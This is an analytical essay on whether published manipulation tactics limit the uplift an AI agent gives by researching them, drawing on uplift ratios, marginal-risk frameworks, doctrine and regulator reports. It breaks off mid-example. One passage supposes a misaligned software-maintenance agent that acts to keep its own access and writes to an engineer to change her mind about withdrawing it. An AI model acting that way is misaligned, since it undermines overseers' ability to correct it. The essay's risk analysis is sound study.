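# Does the public record on manipulation tactics reduce what an AI agent gains by researching them?

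## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

Governments, armies, regulators and academic researchers have published a great deal about how people manipulate one another, and anyone may lawfully read it. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, files and messaging. It can gather and summarise this public record on request. People disagree about whether that makes manipulation easier. One argument is that the agent adds little, since it repeats what governments have already published. The reply is that an AI could apply the same tactics more systematically, and to more people, than any earlier reader of the same documents.

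A user might ask an agent to go through government and policy documents and write a report on manipulation tactics, sorted by type, with an example of each. The agent runs its searches, opens a few dozen files, none of them secret, takes notes and returns thirty pages. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites documents of this kind as background, including a framework for Army capabilities, a NATO page and a statement by US agencies. The paper tests whether language models will write posts for state influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape opinion, usually while hiding who is behind them. The user might be a teacher preparing a class on propaganda or someone planning to defraud pensioners, and the request would read the same either way. The dispute is about what the agent has added if the user is planning the fraud.

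### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, including by deception. Persuasion means any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. It includes both manipulation and rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" in this broad sense in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, though some philosophers reserve the word for rational persuasion.

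Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, illustrate deception with someone who wants a partner to clean the house. The same household can supply the neighbouring cases:

- Rational persuasion offers reasons that the partner can weigh. There are ants in the kitchen, and they come for the crumbs.
- Deception plants a false belief. He tells her that her mother is coming to visit, and she reasons quite sensibly from a premise that isn't true. This is one form of manipulation.
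- Manipulation can also do without a lie. He knows she worries about being lazy, and he works on the worry until cleaning feels like the only way to be rid of it.
- Coercion changes the options and leaves the reasoning alone. He will throw out her books unless the house is clean by six.
- Nudging changes the setting in which she chooses. He leaves the vacuum cleaner in the middle of the hall.

The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion in similar terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes a passage in which he says that manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but perverts how she chooses among them.

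The line between manipulation and nudging is less clear, and philosophers have reached no consensus on which nudges manipulate. Susser and colleagues think that nutrition labels don't, because they help people stop and think. They think a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level plausibly does manipulate, because it relies on a bias the customer isn't aware of. Defenders of nudges answer that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Passengers in a packed subway car can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

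There is no agreed definition of manipulation either. Most proposals treat it as a way of bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each has counterexamples. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes close to this view when it describes changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. But a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows exactly what the other person wants. Defining manipulation as trickery also excludes nagging, which need not create any false beliefs. Defining it as pressure includes nagging but excludes a quiet lie. Defining it as any influence that isn't rational is far too broad, because that would include wearing a clean shirt to an interview.

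"Bypassing or impairing" is a compromise. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, similarly describes manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements, often but not necessarily covertly. Nagging then counts as manipulation when it wears down someone's judgement, but not when it merely annoys them. Such borderline cases matter little to the dispute over public documents. A scammer who invents a lover for a lonely widower is manipulating him by nearly any definition.

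Cases that mix rational persuasion with manipulation are harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session, and a language model can do both in one paragraph.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting change goes against the person's interests. Both sides can agree that lying to a pensioner is wrong in itself, but they disagree about outcome harm, specifically whether the agent's thirty pages lead to more pensioners losing their savings.

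### Uplift

Uplift is the difference between the harm an actor causes with a given AI capability and the harm the same actor causes without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report on malicious uses of its model Claude, describes uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. This description comes from a chapter on hacking, so it needs some adapting for manipulation. Speed would be how soon a campaign starts and how fast it responds to events. Scale would be the number of people it addresses, and depth would be how extensively it engages each of them, from a single leaflet to a month of conversation.

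Much depends on what "without AI" includes. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, set the baseline at what a determined user could do with open documents, search engines and ordinary software. They propose to measure harmful uplift as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

H is how well people perform a task with those conventional tools, and HAI is how well they perform it with the AI's help. The ratio of HAI to H is 1 if the AI added nothing and 5 if it multiplied performance by five. If people could not do the task without the AI, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given someone an entirely new capability.

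The answer depends on the task, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the would-be fraudster can write a plan that experts mark 8 out of 10 with a search engine, and one they mark 9 with the agent's report. For planning, U is 9/8, or about 1.1. Suppose also that he can correspond with 20 victims by hand, and with 2,000 if an agent writes the letters. For correspondence, U is 100. The small gain in planning is research uplift, which comes from the agent finding, reading and organising information. The large gain in correspondence is application uplift, which comes from the AI carrying out the tactics by writing, conversing, adapting and repeating.

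El-Sayed and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in setting the scope of their paper. They include an AI's own conversations with people and any text that a user could forward word for word, such as a message urging someone to vote for a party. They exclude information about which persuasive strategies exist or how to engage in manipulation. Their scope would therefore include a begging letter based on the thirty-page report, but not the report itself. They are only limiting what they study, though, and do not claim that the excluded information is harmless.

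The example leaves out target research, which is collecting facts about the victims. Susser and colleagues describe how the data people leave online can show when a particular person is anxious or short of money. No army manual contains the name of a widow in Leeds who has just sold her house, so an argument about published tactics doesn't apply to this kind of research.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. This is a fair warning, since uplift can be zero or negative. It would be negative if, for example, the agent's report were full of mistakes and the fraudster believed them.

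### Who might gain

An agent adds something only for somebody, and the debate tends to slide between three parties.

The reader learns something from the thirty pages, or at least saves a few hours of research. If he then manipulates other people, he does it himself.

The operator has the agent carry out the tactics by writing letters, holding conversations and changing its approach in response to the answers. The operator may never read the report and doesn't need to understand why the tactics work. One person can be both reader and operator, but gains different things in each role.

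The agent can also gain if it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its user gave it. For example, an agent that maintains a company's software might, because of a fault in its training, act to keep its own access to the system. If an engineer proposed to withdraw that access and the agent wrote to her, the gain would be a better chance of changing her mind, whether by fair or unfair means.

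Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for dangerous capabilities in its models, lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning a risk that people use a model to cause harm. It treats misalignment, where the model's own aims are at fault, separately. The manipulation threshold, which Google calls exploratory, applies to a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of interactions with it, likely resulting in additional harm at severe scale relative to a baseline without generative AI. Compiling reports on manipulation, even excellent ones, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to meet that description.

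### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Governments, armies, regulators and researchers have already published the tactics.
2. Anyone who would misuse the tactics can already obtain them, and the model has probably learned them in training.
3. Research returns only what the documents contain.

Therefore, an agent that researches the tactics adds little.

The argument can be stated using the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. Under premises 1 and 2, H is high because the fraudster can already find the tactics with a search engine. Under premise 3, HAI is not much higher than H, because the agent can't give him anything that the documents lack. If all three premises hold, U for research is close to 1. The argument also has practical appeal, because refusing would deny the teacher her report without keeping the tactics from the fraudster.

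Premise 2 needs separate support for the step from "published" to "within reach of whoever would misuse it", because a document can sit on a public server for years without being noticed by the people who would profit from it. The premise also combines two claims about different parties, and either could be true while the other is false. The first is that a fraudster can find the documents, which affects what the reader gains. The second is that the model was trained on the same material, which affects what the agent and its operator gain, since the agent would then not need to look up the tactics.

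The conclusion is worded as "little" rather than "nothing" because an agent saves somebody a few days of searching the files. The argument needs those days to make little difference to the harm done, but none of the three premises guarantees that.

### The reply, read in two ways

Those who make the reply accept that the tactics are old. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) states that techniques of persuasion and marketing already existed and that AI amplifies their reach and effectiveness. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons to regard generative AI as a new kind of persuasion risk: a model can adjust its strategy to each answer, it can keep a conversation going long enough to persuade someone in steps too small to notice, and humans do not review the vast number of conversations that models hold. Better knowledge of tactics is not among these reasons. Quelle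 and colleagues add that influence operations used to need large budgets and many staff because people had to produce the content by hand.

When stated loosely, the reply conflates two objections, because the word "systematically" can describe either how the agent reads or how it acts.

If it describes the reading, the reply denies premise 3, that research returns only what the documents contain. An agent that works through four hundred documents can compare them, notice that an army manual and a consumer regulator describe the same trick under different names, and pick out the tactics that suit a particular purpose. No single document contains that selection. On this interpretation, the thirty pages are themselves the problem, and the reader gains from them even if he never uses an AI again. A defender of the argument can say that any patient person could have made the same comparison, and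 the disagreement is then about how many would-be manipulators are patient.

If "systematically" describes the acting, all three premises can hold, and so can the conclusion, as long as it is only about research. It doesn't cover what happens once the agent starts writing to people. The operator may gain a great deal even though the reader gains next to nothing. This blocks a further step that is easy to take without noticing, from "researching the tactics adds little" to "the agent adds little", but strictly speaking it doesn't rebut the argument.

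A developer would act differently on the two readings. If premise 3 is false, the developer has some reason to restrict reports like the one in the example, though some of the burden would fall on the teacher. If the premise is true and the danger lies in application, refusing the report protects hardly anyone, and the developer would do better to look for invented identities and mass letter-writing. The readings are compatible, so a developer might have to do both.

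Neither reading quite fits the case where the agent itself gains. When the same system reads the documents and writes the messages, it already has its notes in front of it as it writes, so any benefit from the research would appear as more effective use of the tactics. How large that benefit could be depends on how well the model had learned the tactics before it looked anything up.

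## What the public record contains, and whom it helps

The first premise is correct that a great deal is in print, but the people who published it had their own purposes. An army publishes doctrine so that its officers plan in the same way, and a consumer regulator publishes reports partly so that companies know what it objects to. Almost nobody has written for someone deciding what to say to a particular pensioner, so that person has to work out how much of the material applies.

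### Military doctrine

Armies have published some of the most detailed documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations* (November 2014) is the US doctrine for what the armed forces used to call psychological operations. These are planned efforts to influence the emotions, motives and reasoning of foreign audiences, and ultimately their behaviour.

Plenty of this work isn't manipulation. In the summer of 2012, a five-person team, with help from three marines, produced five radio messages telling people in coastal Guatemala that the American and Guatemalan governments were working together against drug smugglers. The doctrine also allows messages whose American origin the government acknowledges late or, with the right authorisation, not at all. These are closer to the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues describe.

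The doctrine divides the work into seven phases. Planners set an objective, and analysts study which groups are open to influence and able to bring the objective about. Staff then plan a series of messages and actions for one audience and one objective, and design the individual broadcasts or leaflets. Commanders approve the series, units deliver it, and assessors look for changes in behaviour. A reader learns a vocabulary and a sensible order of work from this, as they might from an advertising textbook.

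He doesn't get the results of the second phase, where most of the knowledge about people comes in. According to the Joint Chiefs, the data for studying an audience come from both classified and open sources. Their most complete archive of past studies is on a secret military network, alongside message traffic going back to October 1989. The public can read that the archive exists. Some of the rules aren't public either. The Department of Defense's instruction to its own staff, *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), has a public web page that gives a title, a date and a notice that the site may not post controlled documents.

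Doctrine also depends on feedback that no manual can include. NATO's *AJP-10.1 Information Operations* (2023) directs staff to predict the cognitive effect of an activity and then track how each audience behaves. In Afghanistan, the American task force for information operations had a separate assessment section of social scientists, media analysts and cultural advisers, who used opinion surveys, focus groups and interviews. The published doctrine describes their method, but their findings about a particular Afghan district would be of little use in Leeds, even if an agent had them.

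The evidence that the tactics worked is thin. The Joint Chiefs credit the Guatemalan broadcasts with positive effects within weeks, including a change in the smugglers' routes. But the broadcasts supported a military and police operation that was seizing boats, cash and cocaine, so smugglers had good reason to change routes even if they never heard the broadcasts. The Joint Chiefs themselves acknowledge that such effects are hard to attribute, because rival messages and unexpected events also shape what an audience does.

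### Intelligence manuals and election inquiries

The Central Intelligence Agency wrote *KUBARK Counterintelligence Interrogation* in 1963 and released it in 1997, with passages blacked out, after a request from the Baltimore Sun. It is a handbook for questioning people in custody, and it covers both coercion and psychological pressure that stops short of it. The handbook sorts the people under questioning into nine personality types, though it concedes that most such schemes are of dubious validity. It is also less useful to anyone who, unlike an interrogator, doesn't control the room, the schedule and whether the other person can leave. A pensioner contacted by phone, for example, can hang up.

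Inquiries into election interference document actual cases. In October 2019 the US Senate's intelligence committee published *Russia's Use of Social Media*, the second volume of its report on the 2016 election. It describes how staff of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans online. The committee concluded that they targeted Black Americans more than any other group. A reader can learn which identities the staff invented and which disputes they joined.

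The public record shows what the operators tried, which may not be what worked. In their public assessment of January 2017, the US intelligence agencies made no judgement about whether the Russian campaign had affected the election result. An inquiry also describes the platforms and the public as they were in a particular year. Someone who copied the 2016 campaign today would be copying accounts that the platforms found and removed, without knowing whether those accounts had changed anyone's mind.

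### Regulators

In September 2022 the FTC, the US consumer regulator, published a staff report called *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they didn't mean to make. Examples include a pre-ticked box and a cancellation page that is nearly impossible to find. The staff found dark patterns in online shops, cookie banners, children's apps and subscription sales. They grouped the common ones by purpose: misleading people or disguising advertisements, obstructing cancellation, burying terms and fees, and tricking people into sharing data.

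These designs are easy to copy, and anyone who has tried to cancel a gym membership has probably seen one. The FTC points out that shops used similar tricks long before the internet. Online companies, however, can collect more personal data and run experiments to find which dark patterns work best. They seldom publish the results. A small seller who reads the FTC's report learns that pre-ticked boxes exist, but not how many of his own customers would leave one ticked.

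Academic researchers have filled part of this gap. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered American adults a dubious identity theft protection plan. About 11% accepted it when the screens were neutral, 26% when they contained mild dark patterns and 42% when they contained aggressive ones. The researchers assigned people to the screens at random, so this is far better evidence than exists for the Guatemalan broadcasts, though it covers only one product and one kind of purchase.

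The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are closer to the subject of AI manipulation and probably less useful to a manipulator. The Commission adopted the non-binding guidelines on 4 February 2025 to encourage consistent application of the bans in the EU's AI Act (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the ban on manipulation into its elements, the first being an AI system that uses "subliminal, purposefully manipulative, or deceptive techniques", and pairs them with examples from the draft guidelines. These elements and examples help a lawyer decide whether a product is legal, but a fraudster who already knows he is deceiving people gains nothing from learning how the law classifies it.

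Lawmakers can also ban a tactic without good evidence that it works. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the ban supports an older European rule against subliminal techniques in advertising. James Vicary, a market researcher, did much to raise public fear of such techniques when he claimed in 1957 that he had sold more popcorn by flashing messages on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted that he had collected too little data for the result to be meaningful.

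### Behavioural science for officials

Guides for civil servants come closest to a general list of what influences people. *MINDSPACE* (Dolan, Hallsworth and colleagues, 2010) condenses the research into nine influences whose initials spell the title: messenger, incentives, norms, defaults, salience, priming, affect, commitments and ego. For example, people listen to some messengers more than others and tend to keep an option that has already been set for them. The Cabinet Office commissioned the guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, to help officials with problems such as crime, obesity and low retirement savings, but most of the influences it lists would also be familiar to a con man.

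According to the paper, much remains uncertain about how long the effects last, whether they carry over from one setting to another, and whether what works on one part of the population works on the rest. Some attempts backfire. Telling people how many of their neighbours are obese may make obesity seem normal, and paying people for something they used to do for free may make them less willing to do it unpaid. These are serious gaps for a would-be manipulator, who needs to know how a particular person will respond.

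Some of the science has also failed to replicate. The guide mentions that people tend to like someone more who hands them a hot drink rather than a cold one, though it adds that the everyday effect of such findings is unclear. Chabris, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, repeated two well-known experiments behind this idea with more than three times as many participants and found effects close to zero.

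Published studies also appear to overstate the effects of nudges. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two large American nudge units, which are teams that test such methods for governments. The published nudges raised the share of people doing the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the nudge units' trials, including unpublished ones. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to journals' preference for striking results.

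Nudges are often harmless, and a fraudster's methods may work better or worse than a government's letters. But anyone who learns about influence from the published literature is likely to overestimate how well it works. An AI agent that summarises the literature will repeat the exaggeration unless it also finds the corrections.

### Catalogues of tactics

Analysts who study influence operations have built catalogues for their own use, and the best known is DISARM. According to *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, a guide by Debunk.org, which investigates such operations, version 1.6.1 lists 16 tactics and 391 techniques. The tactics are an operator's goals at each stage, from planning to assessment, and the techniques are the specific actions used to achieve them. Each has a code, such as T0085.001 for AI-generated text.

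The DISARM framework is the strongest evidence for the first premise. The DISARM Foundation's *FAQs* describe it as publicly available for anyone to use under a Creative Commons licence, so people who run influence operations can use it too. Anyone who wants a list of tactics sorted by type can already use the one volunteers made, and the agent's thirty pages would mostly be a shorter version of it.

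Each entry in the catalogue records that operators have used a technique. As Debunk.org makes clear, the entries don't measure how many people saw the result or whether it changed anyone's beliefs. A technique can therefore be listed because it works, or because it is cheap and operators keep using it out of habit.

### What a reader would still lack

The public record contains the names and categories of manipulation tactics, a sequence of steps, and past cases, so the first premise holds for the kind of report the user requested. It does not hold for everything a manipulator needs, which also includes facts about the target, a sense of which approach suits that person now, enough practice to carry it out, and a way to tell whether it is working.

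*AI in Precision Persuasion* (Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts, 2024) shows what the public record supplies and what it leaves out. Working for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, the researchers took the role of an adversary and modelled a campaign aimed at social media users. They took their theory from COM-B, a published model that explains behaviour by people's capability, opportunity and motivation. To fill in those categories, they needed data on actual accounts, such as what people posted and what interested them.

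They report that even limited data gave them enough insight to generate powerful messages for a narrow audience. "Powerful" is their own assessment, and it is easier to write a message that looks well targeted than to change someone's mind with it. Still, the experiment suggests that the missing facts about targets may be less of an obstacle than they appear.

Practical skill is harder to get from documents. A fraudster can read that flattery lowers people's guard and still flatter so clumsily that the pensioner hangs up. He improves by making calls, and he also learns from them what works this month. He can't get this from reading more files, whether he does it himself or has an agent do it. That supports the argument's conclusion about research, though it narrows the premise. It also leaves room for the reply, because an agent that writes to people can learn from their answers.

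### Whether knowing the tactics protects people

The teacher in the example wants her report because she thinks pupils who know the tricks will be harder to fool. The evidence on this is mixed, but if she is right, publishing the tactics helps their targets as well as their users, and an agent that explains them clearly adds to the protection.

The most encouraging research is on inoculation, which means teaching people about a manipulative tactic before they encounter it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He gave people weak attacks on beliefs they had never had to defend, such as the value of brushing their teeth, along with answers to those attacks. This helped them keep those beliefs when they later faced a stronger attack.

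Later researchers applied the method to tactics instead of particular beliefs, so that one lesson might protect against many false claims. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media*, made short videos about five techniques, including scapegoating and false choices between two options. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 participants, people who watched the videos got better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The team then ran videos as YouTube advertisements and asked 22,632 users one test question. Those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5% more often.

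An effect of this size can do some good when an advertisement reaches millions of people. But someone who recognises scapegoating in a quiz may still be fooled by a practised liar, and greater suspicion isn't always better judgement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination between True and Fake News*, reanalysed studies of games that teach people the tricks of misinformation. Players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. Similarly, a pensioner who distrusts every caller is safer from fraudsters, but she may also hang up when her bank calls to warn her about fraud.

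People who know about dark patterns don't always escape them either. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people in Britain and took their title from one answer: *"I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it. It's Ridiculous!"* Respondents generally knew that designs could influence them, but this didn't equip them to resist, and many were unsure what harm the designs might do. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't measure how much awareness helps. But the finding makes sense, because someone who understands why a cancellation page is confusing still has to get through it.

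The most discouraging result comes from two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Participants wrote about contested issues while an AI assistant suggested ways to complete their sentences, and the researchers had biased its suggestions towards one side. Participants' answers to a survey afterwards showed that their own attitudes had moved towards the AI's position.

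The researchers varied the direction of the assistant's bias by topic. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Participants' attitudes shifted in the same direction as the assistant's bias on each topic. Its suggestions also influenced them more than similar material shown as static text, so the content alone does not explain the whole effect.

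Warning participants about the bias made no difference, whether the researchers did so beforehand or afterwards. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, told reporters that "nothing helped". The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, adds that most users found the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and that a 1997 paper had also found warnings ineffective. UNN writes of chatbots imposing their views, which slightly overstates the finding, because participants were writing an essay with an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences, rather than arguing with a chatbot.

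This may be why the inoculation studies had better results. People judging a suspicious post for a researcher are looking for the trick, while people writing a paragraph about fracking are focused on the topic. An inoculation video also explains and shows a particular technique, whereas a warning that an AI is biased leaves users to find the bias themselves, and they have no reason to correct suggestions that seem balanced to them. The experiments were not designed to compare the two kinds of lesson, so this explanation is a guess.

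If it is right, the most useful publications for a pensioner are narrow ones. "Fraudsters exploit trust" is true but gives her little she can act on. "Your bank will never ask for your PIN" works even if she likes the caller and believes him, because she only has to notice that he asked for it. A thirty-page report on manipulation contains many more general observations than specific warnings like this.

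### What investigators gain

Publication has a clearer benefit for people who look for manipulation professionally. Analysts need common terms before they can compare two operations, and a shared catalogue provides them. If an analyst writes T0085.001 in a Lithuanian report, a French colleague can tell without a translation that the operation used AI-generated text.

Debunk.org illustrates this with two of its own investigations. The first concerned a network of X accounts that spread pro-Kremlin stories. When X appeared to have suspended some of them, the investigators checked the accounts' permanent ID numbers and found that the operators had renamed these accounts and kept using them. In the second, someone posed as a journalist from Meduza, a Russian- and English-language news outlet, and lured candidates in Lithuania's 2024 presidential election into online interviews. The operators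 translated the interviews with AI, dubbed them into Lithuanian and put them on a Belarusian YouTube channel.

The two cases look different, but both reports contain the codes for distorting facts and for aiming content at people in a particular place. An analyst with a hundred reports can count such overlaps to see which techniques recur. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* describes a similar use in the World Health Organization's work against anti-vaccination campaigns in Europe, where teams matched actions to numbered techniques across languages. In 2023 the EU and the United States agreed on a common standard, which includes DISARM, for sharing information about foreign manipulation.

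These accounts come from organisations that maintain or use the framework, so they deserve some scepticism. Coding also takes judgement, and two analysts can file the same behaviour under different techniques. Codes change between versions too. Both of Debunk.org's reports use a code for creating inauthentic accounts that version 1.6.1 no longer contains. A matching code does not prove that the same people ran two operations, because unrelated groups can use the same technique. Investigators still have to establish who was responsible, how far the material spread and what effect it had.

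Even with these limits, the catalogue is probably more useful to investigators than to the people they investigate. An operator already knows which tactics he has used and gains little from having codes for them. An investigator sees only fragments of many operations, and the codes let her compare them with fragments that other people have found. Taking the catalogue down would deprive her of a working tool without removing what the operator knows from experience.

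The record is less developed on how to respond to a tactic once an investigator has identified it. DISARM's companion list contains 140 countermeasures, many of them from a volunteer workshop in 2019, and the DISARM Foundation describes it as less mature than the list of techniques. The countermeasures include censorship, and the list's maintainers advise its users to be cautious.

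## How to measure what research adds to public information

Premise 2 is about what would have happened without the agent. If the fraudster could have obtained the tactics anyway, the thirty-page report leaves him roughly where he was. Nobody can observe the same fraudster both with and without the report, so testing the premise requires choosing something to compare him with. People who disagree about uplift have often chosen different comparisons.

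### Marginal risk

AI researchers have had a similar argument about open models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of these models as the additional risk they pose to society compared with older technologies such as web search, closed models or some other reference point. Uplift is much the same idea applied to a single actor. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, for example, but so can the internet, so the model's accuracy isn't enough to show that it adds risk.

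Kapoor and colleagues recommend six steps for judging marginal risk. In the fraudster's case, an analyst would specify the threat and who is behind it, find out how much pensioners already lose to fraud, and check how well existing defences work. She would then look for evidence that AI adds to the losses, consider how easily banks and families could adapt, and state her assumptions. Existing defences are easy to forget, but a bank that delays unusual transfers will do so whether a person or an AI wrote the letter that prompted them.

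The team applied these steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. A study of personalized scam emails did not examine how models would help anyone get past email services' built-in protections. A study of disinformation had evidence that models make content cheaper to write, but did not consider whether the content works. It also left out the cost of distributing the content through fake profiles that platforms keep trying to remove, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably exceeds the cost of writing it. They add that these gaps don't make the studies wrong, but the studies don't establish whether models increase risk.

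Marginal risk can be large even when the method is already public. People used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others long before generative AI. Kapoor and colleagues still judge the marginal risk of open image models to be considerable, because someone with no editing skill can now make such images of a particular person. They reach the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders can use the new ones too. But image models produce the images instead of explaining how to make them, so they are a better precedent for application uplift than for research uplift.

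Most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### Choosing the baseline

The invented fraudster's plan scored 8 out of 10 with a search engine and 9 with the agent's report, so U, the uplift ratio, was about 1.1. A less patient novice might give up after a page of search results and score 4. If the same report takes him to 9, U is 2.25. If he already scores 8 with an ordinary chatbot, U is about 1.1 again. A trained team of professional influence operators might score 9 without any help and gain nothing from the report.

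All these figures are for the same thirty pages. Vaccaro and colleagues chose a baseline that assumes a determined user, so it suits the people who would try hardest but does not count any gain to those who would otherwise have given up.

Using an existing chatbot as the baseline creates a different problem, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's release policy, which states that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". That is reasonable for a single release, but if five releases in a row each make fraudsters 10% more effective than the last, fraudsters become about 61% more effective overall, even though each release added only 10%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this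 a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that developers don't share a baseline.

European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to add no risk beyond the state of the art. This prevents total risk from creeping upwards, as it could if each new system were allowed to add "little" risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing models with standard tools such as internet search. It rejects comparison with every other available model, because models with poor safeguards are already widespread.

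There is still a case for the chatbot baseline. A developer deciding whether to refuse the thirty-page report may achieve little by refusing if another company's model will write it a minute later. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discuss scientists who use the same excuse, saying that a risky paper does no harm because another group will soon publish the result. They think researchers should disregard this and consider what they would want the whole field to do. They also reject the excuse that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, for the same reason.

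Their advice applies well to rival chatbots, since developers could in principle agree on a policy. It applies less well to army manuals and regulators' reports, which AI developers can't withdraw. A search engine is therefore the better baseline for measuring what AI as a whole has added, while an existing chatbot is better for estimating the effect of one refusal.

### From public to used

Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. They use this comparison to judge arguments like those made in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator. Critics argued that malicious people could easily build their own, and two master's students published a replication partly to prove it.

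On the attackers' side, they consider counterfactual possession, which is whether the attacker would have acquired the knowledge anyway. He might discover it himself or learn it from other attackers. They also consider whether he can absorb and apply what he reads, which requires him to come across the publication, understand it, and find enough in it to act on. Some knowledge meant for defence can also be used for attack. The FTC's report on dark patterns warns consumers and companies, but a dishonest shopkeeper could use it as a list of ideas.

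Publication therefore helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability a "Goldilocks zone."

Counterfactual possession is high for basic manipulation, mainly because people learn it without the public record. Children work out for themselves how to use flattery and guilt, and fraudsters can learn from one another. This helps the argument, because premise 2 could be true of simple tactics even if no criminal has read an army manual. Premise 2 is less secure for material that people rarely discover alone, such as how to plan a series of messages for one audience or test which version works.

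People have to take several steps to use that kind of material, even when it is public. Suppose that 60% of would-be manipulators would look for guidance, 60% of those would find a useful document, half of those would understand it, and half of those could put it into practice. Only 9% of the original group would then use the document. If an agent raised the chances of finding and understanding it to 95% each, about 27% would use it, three times as many, even though the document was already public.

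These percentages are invented, and a defender of the argument can fairly reply that manipulation is easier to understand than virology. If nearly everyone who looks for the tactics already finds and understands them, the agent has little left to improve. It also can't make an unmotivated person look for them, and its report doesn't make anyone more convincing on the phone. But the exercise shows that premise 2 needs evidence about whether people find and understand the tactics, not about which documents are public. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering wrongdoers as a whole, not only the most capable attackers.

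An AI that also carries out the tactics widens the zone, because its user needs less skill. Anthropic's September report describes a similar effect in hacking, where lone operators, including a hacktivist using stolen access keys, kept up attacks on many victims that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common the pattern is. In most of them, the AI itself executed or coordinated the attack, so they are evidence of application uplift.

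Shevlane and Dafoe contrast how well defenders can fix software flaws and social ones. A company can often fix its code within weeks and send the update to every user automatically, so publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. But criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice. No update can remove that habit, and few people would want to lose it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases.

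A published paper reaches both attackers and defenders, but an agent's report goes only to the person who requested it. Pupils may benefit if their teacher requested the report, but a report sent to a fraudster gives defenders no warning.

### A simple model of scale

The gain to one fraudster also has to be combined with the number of people he contacts. The simplest way to do this is

successes = people reached × chance of success per person

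Suppose that a fraudster writes to 1,000 people and deceives 2.0% of them. Researching the tactics would raise his chance of success to 2.1%. Automating the letters would let him reach 1,000,000 people. These invented figures give four possible results:

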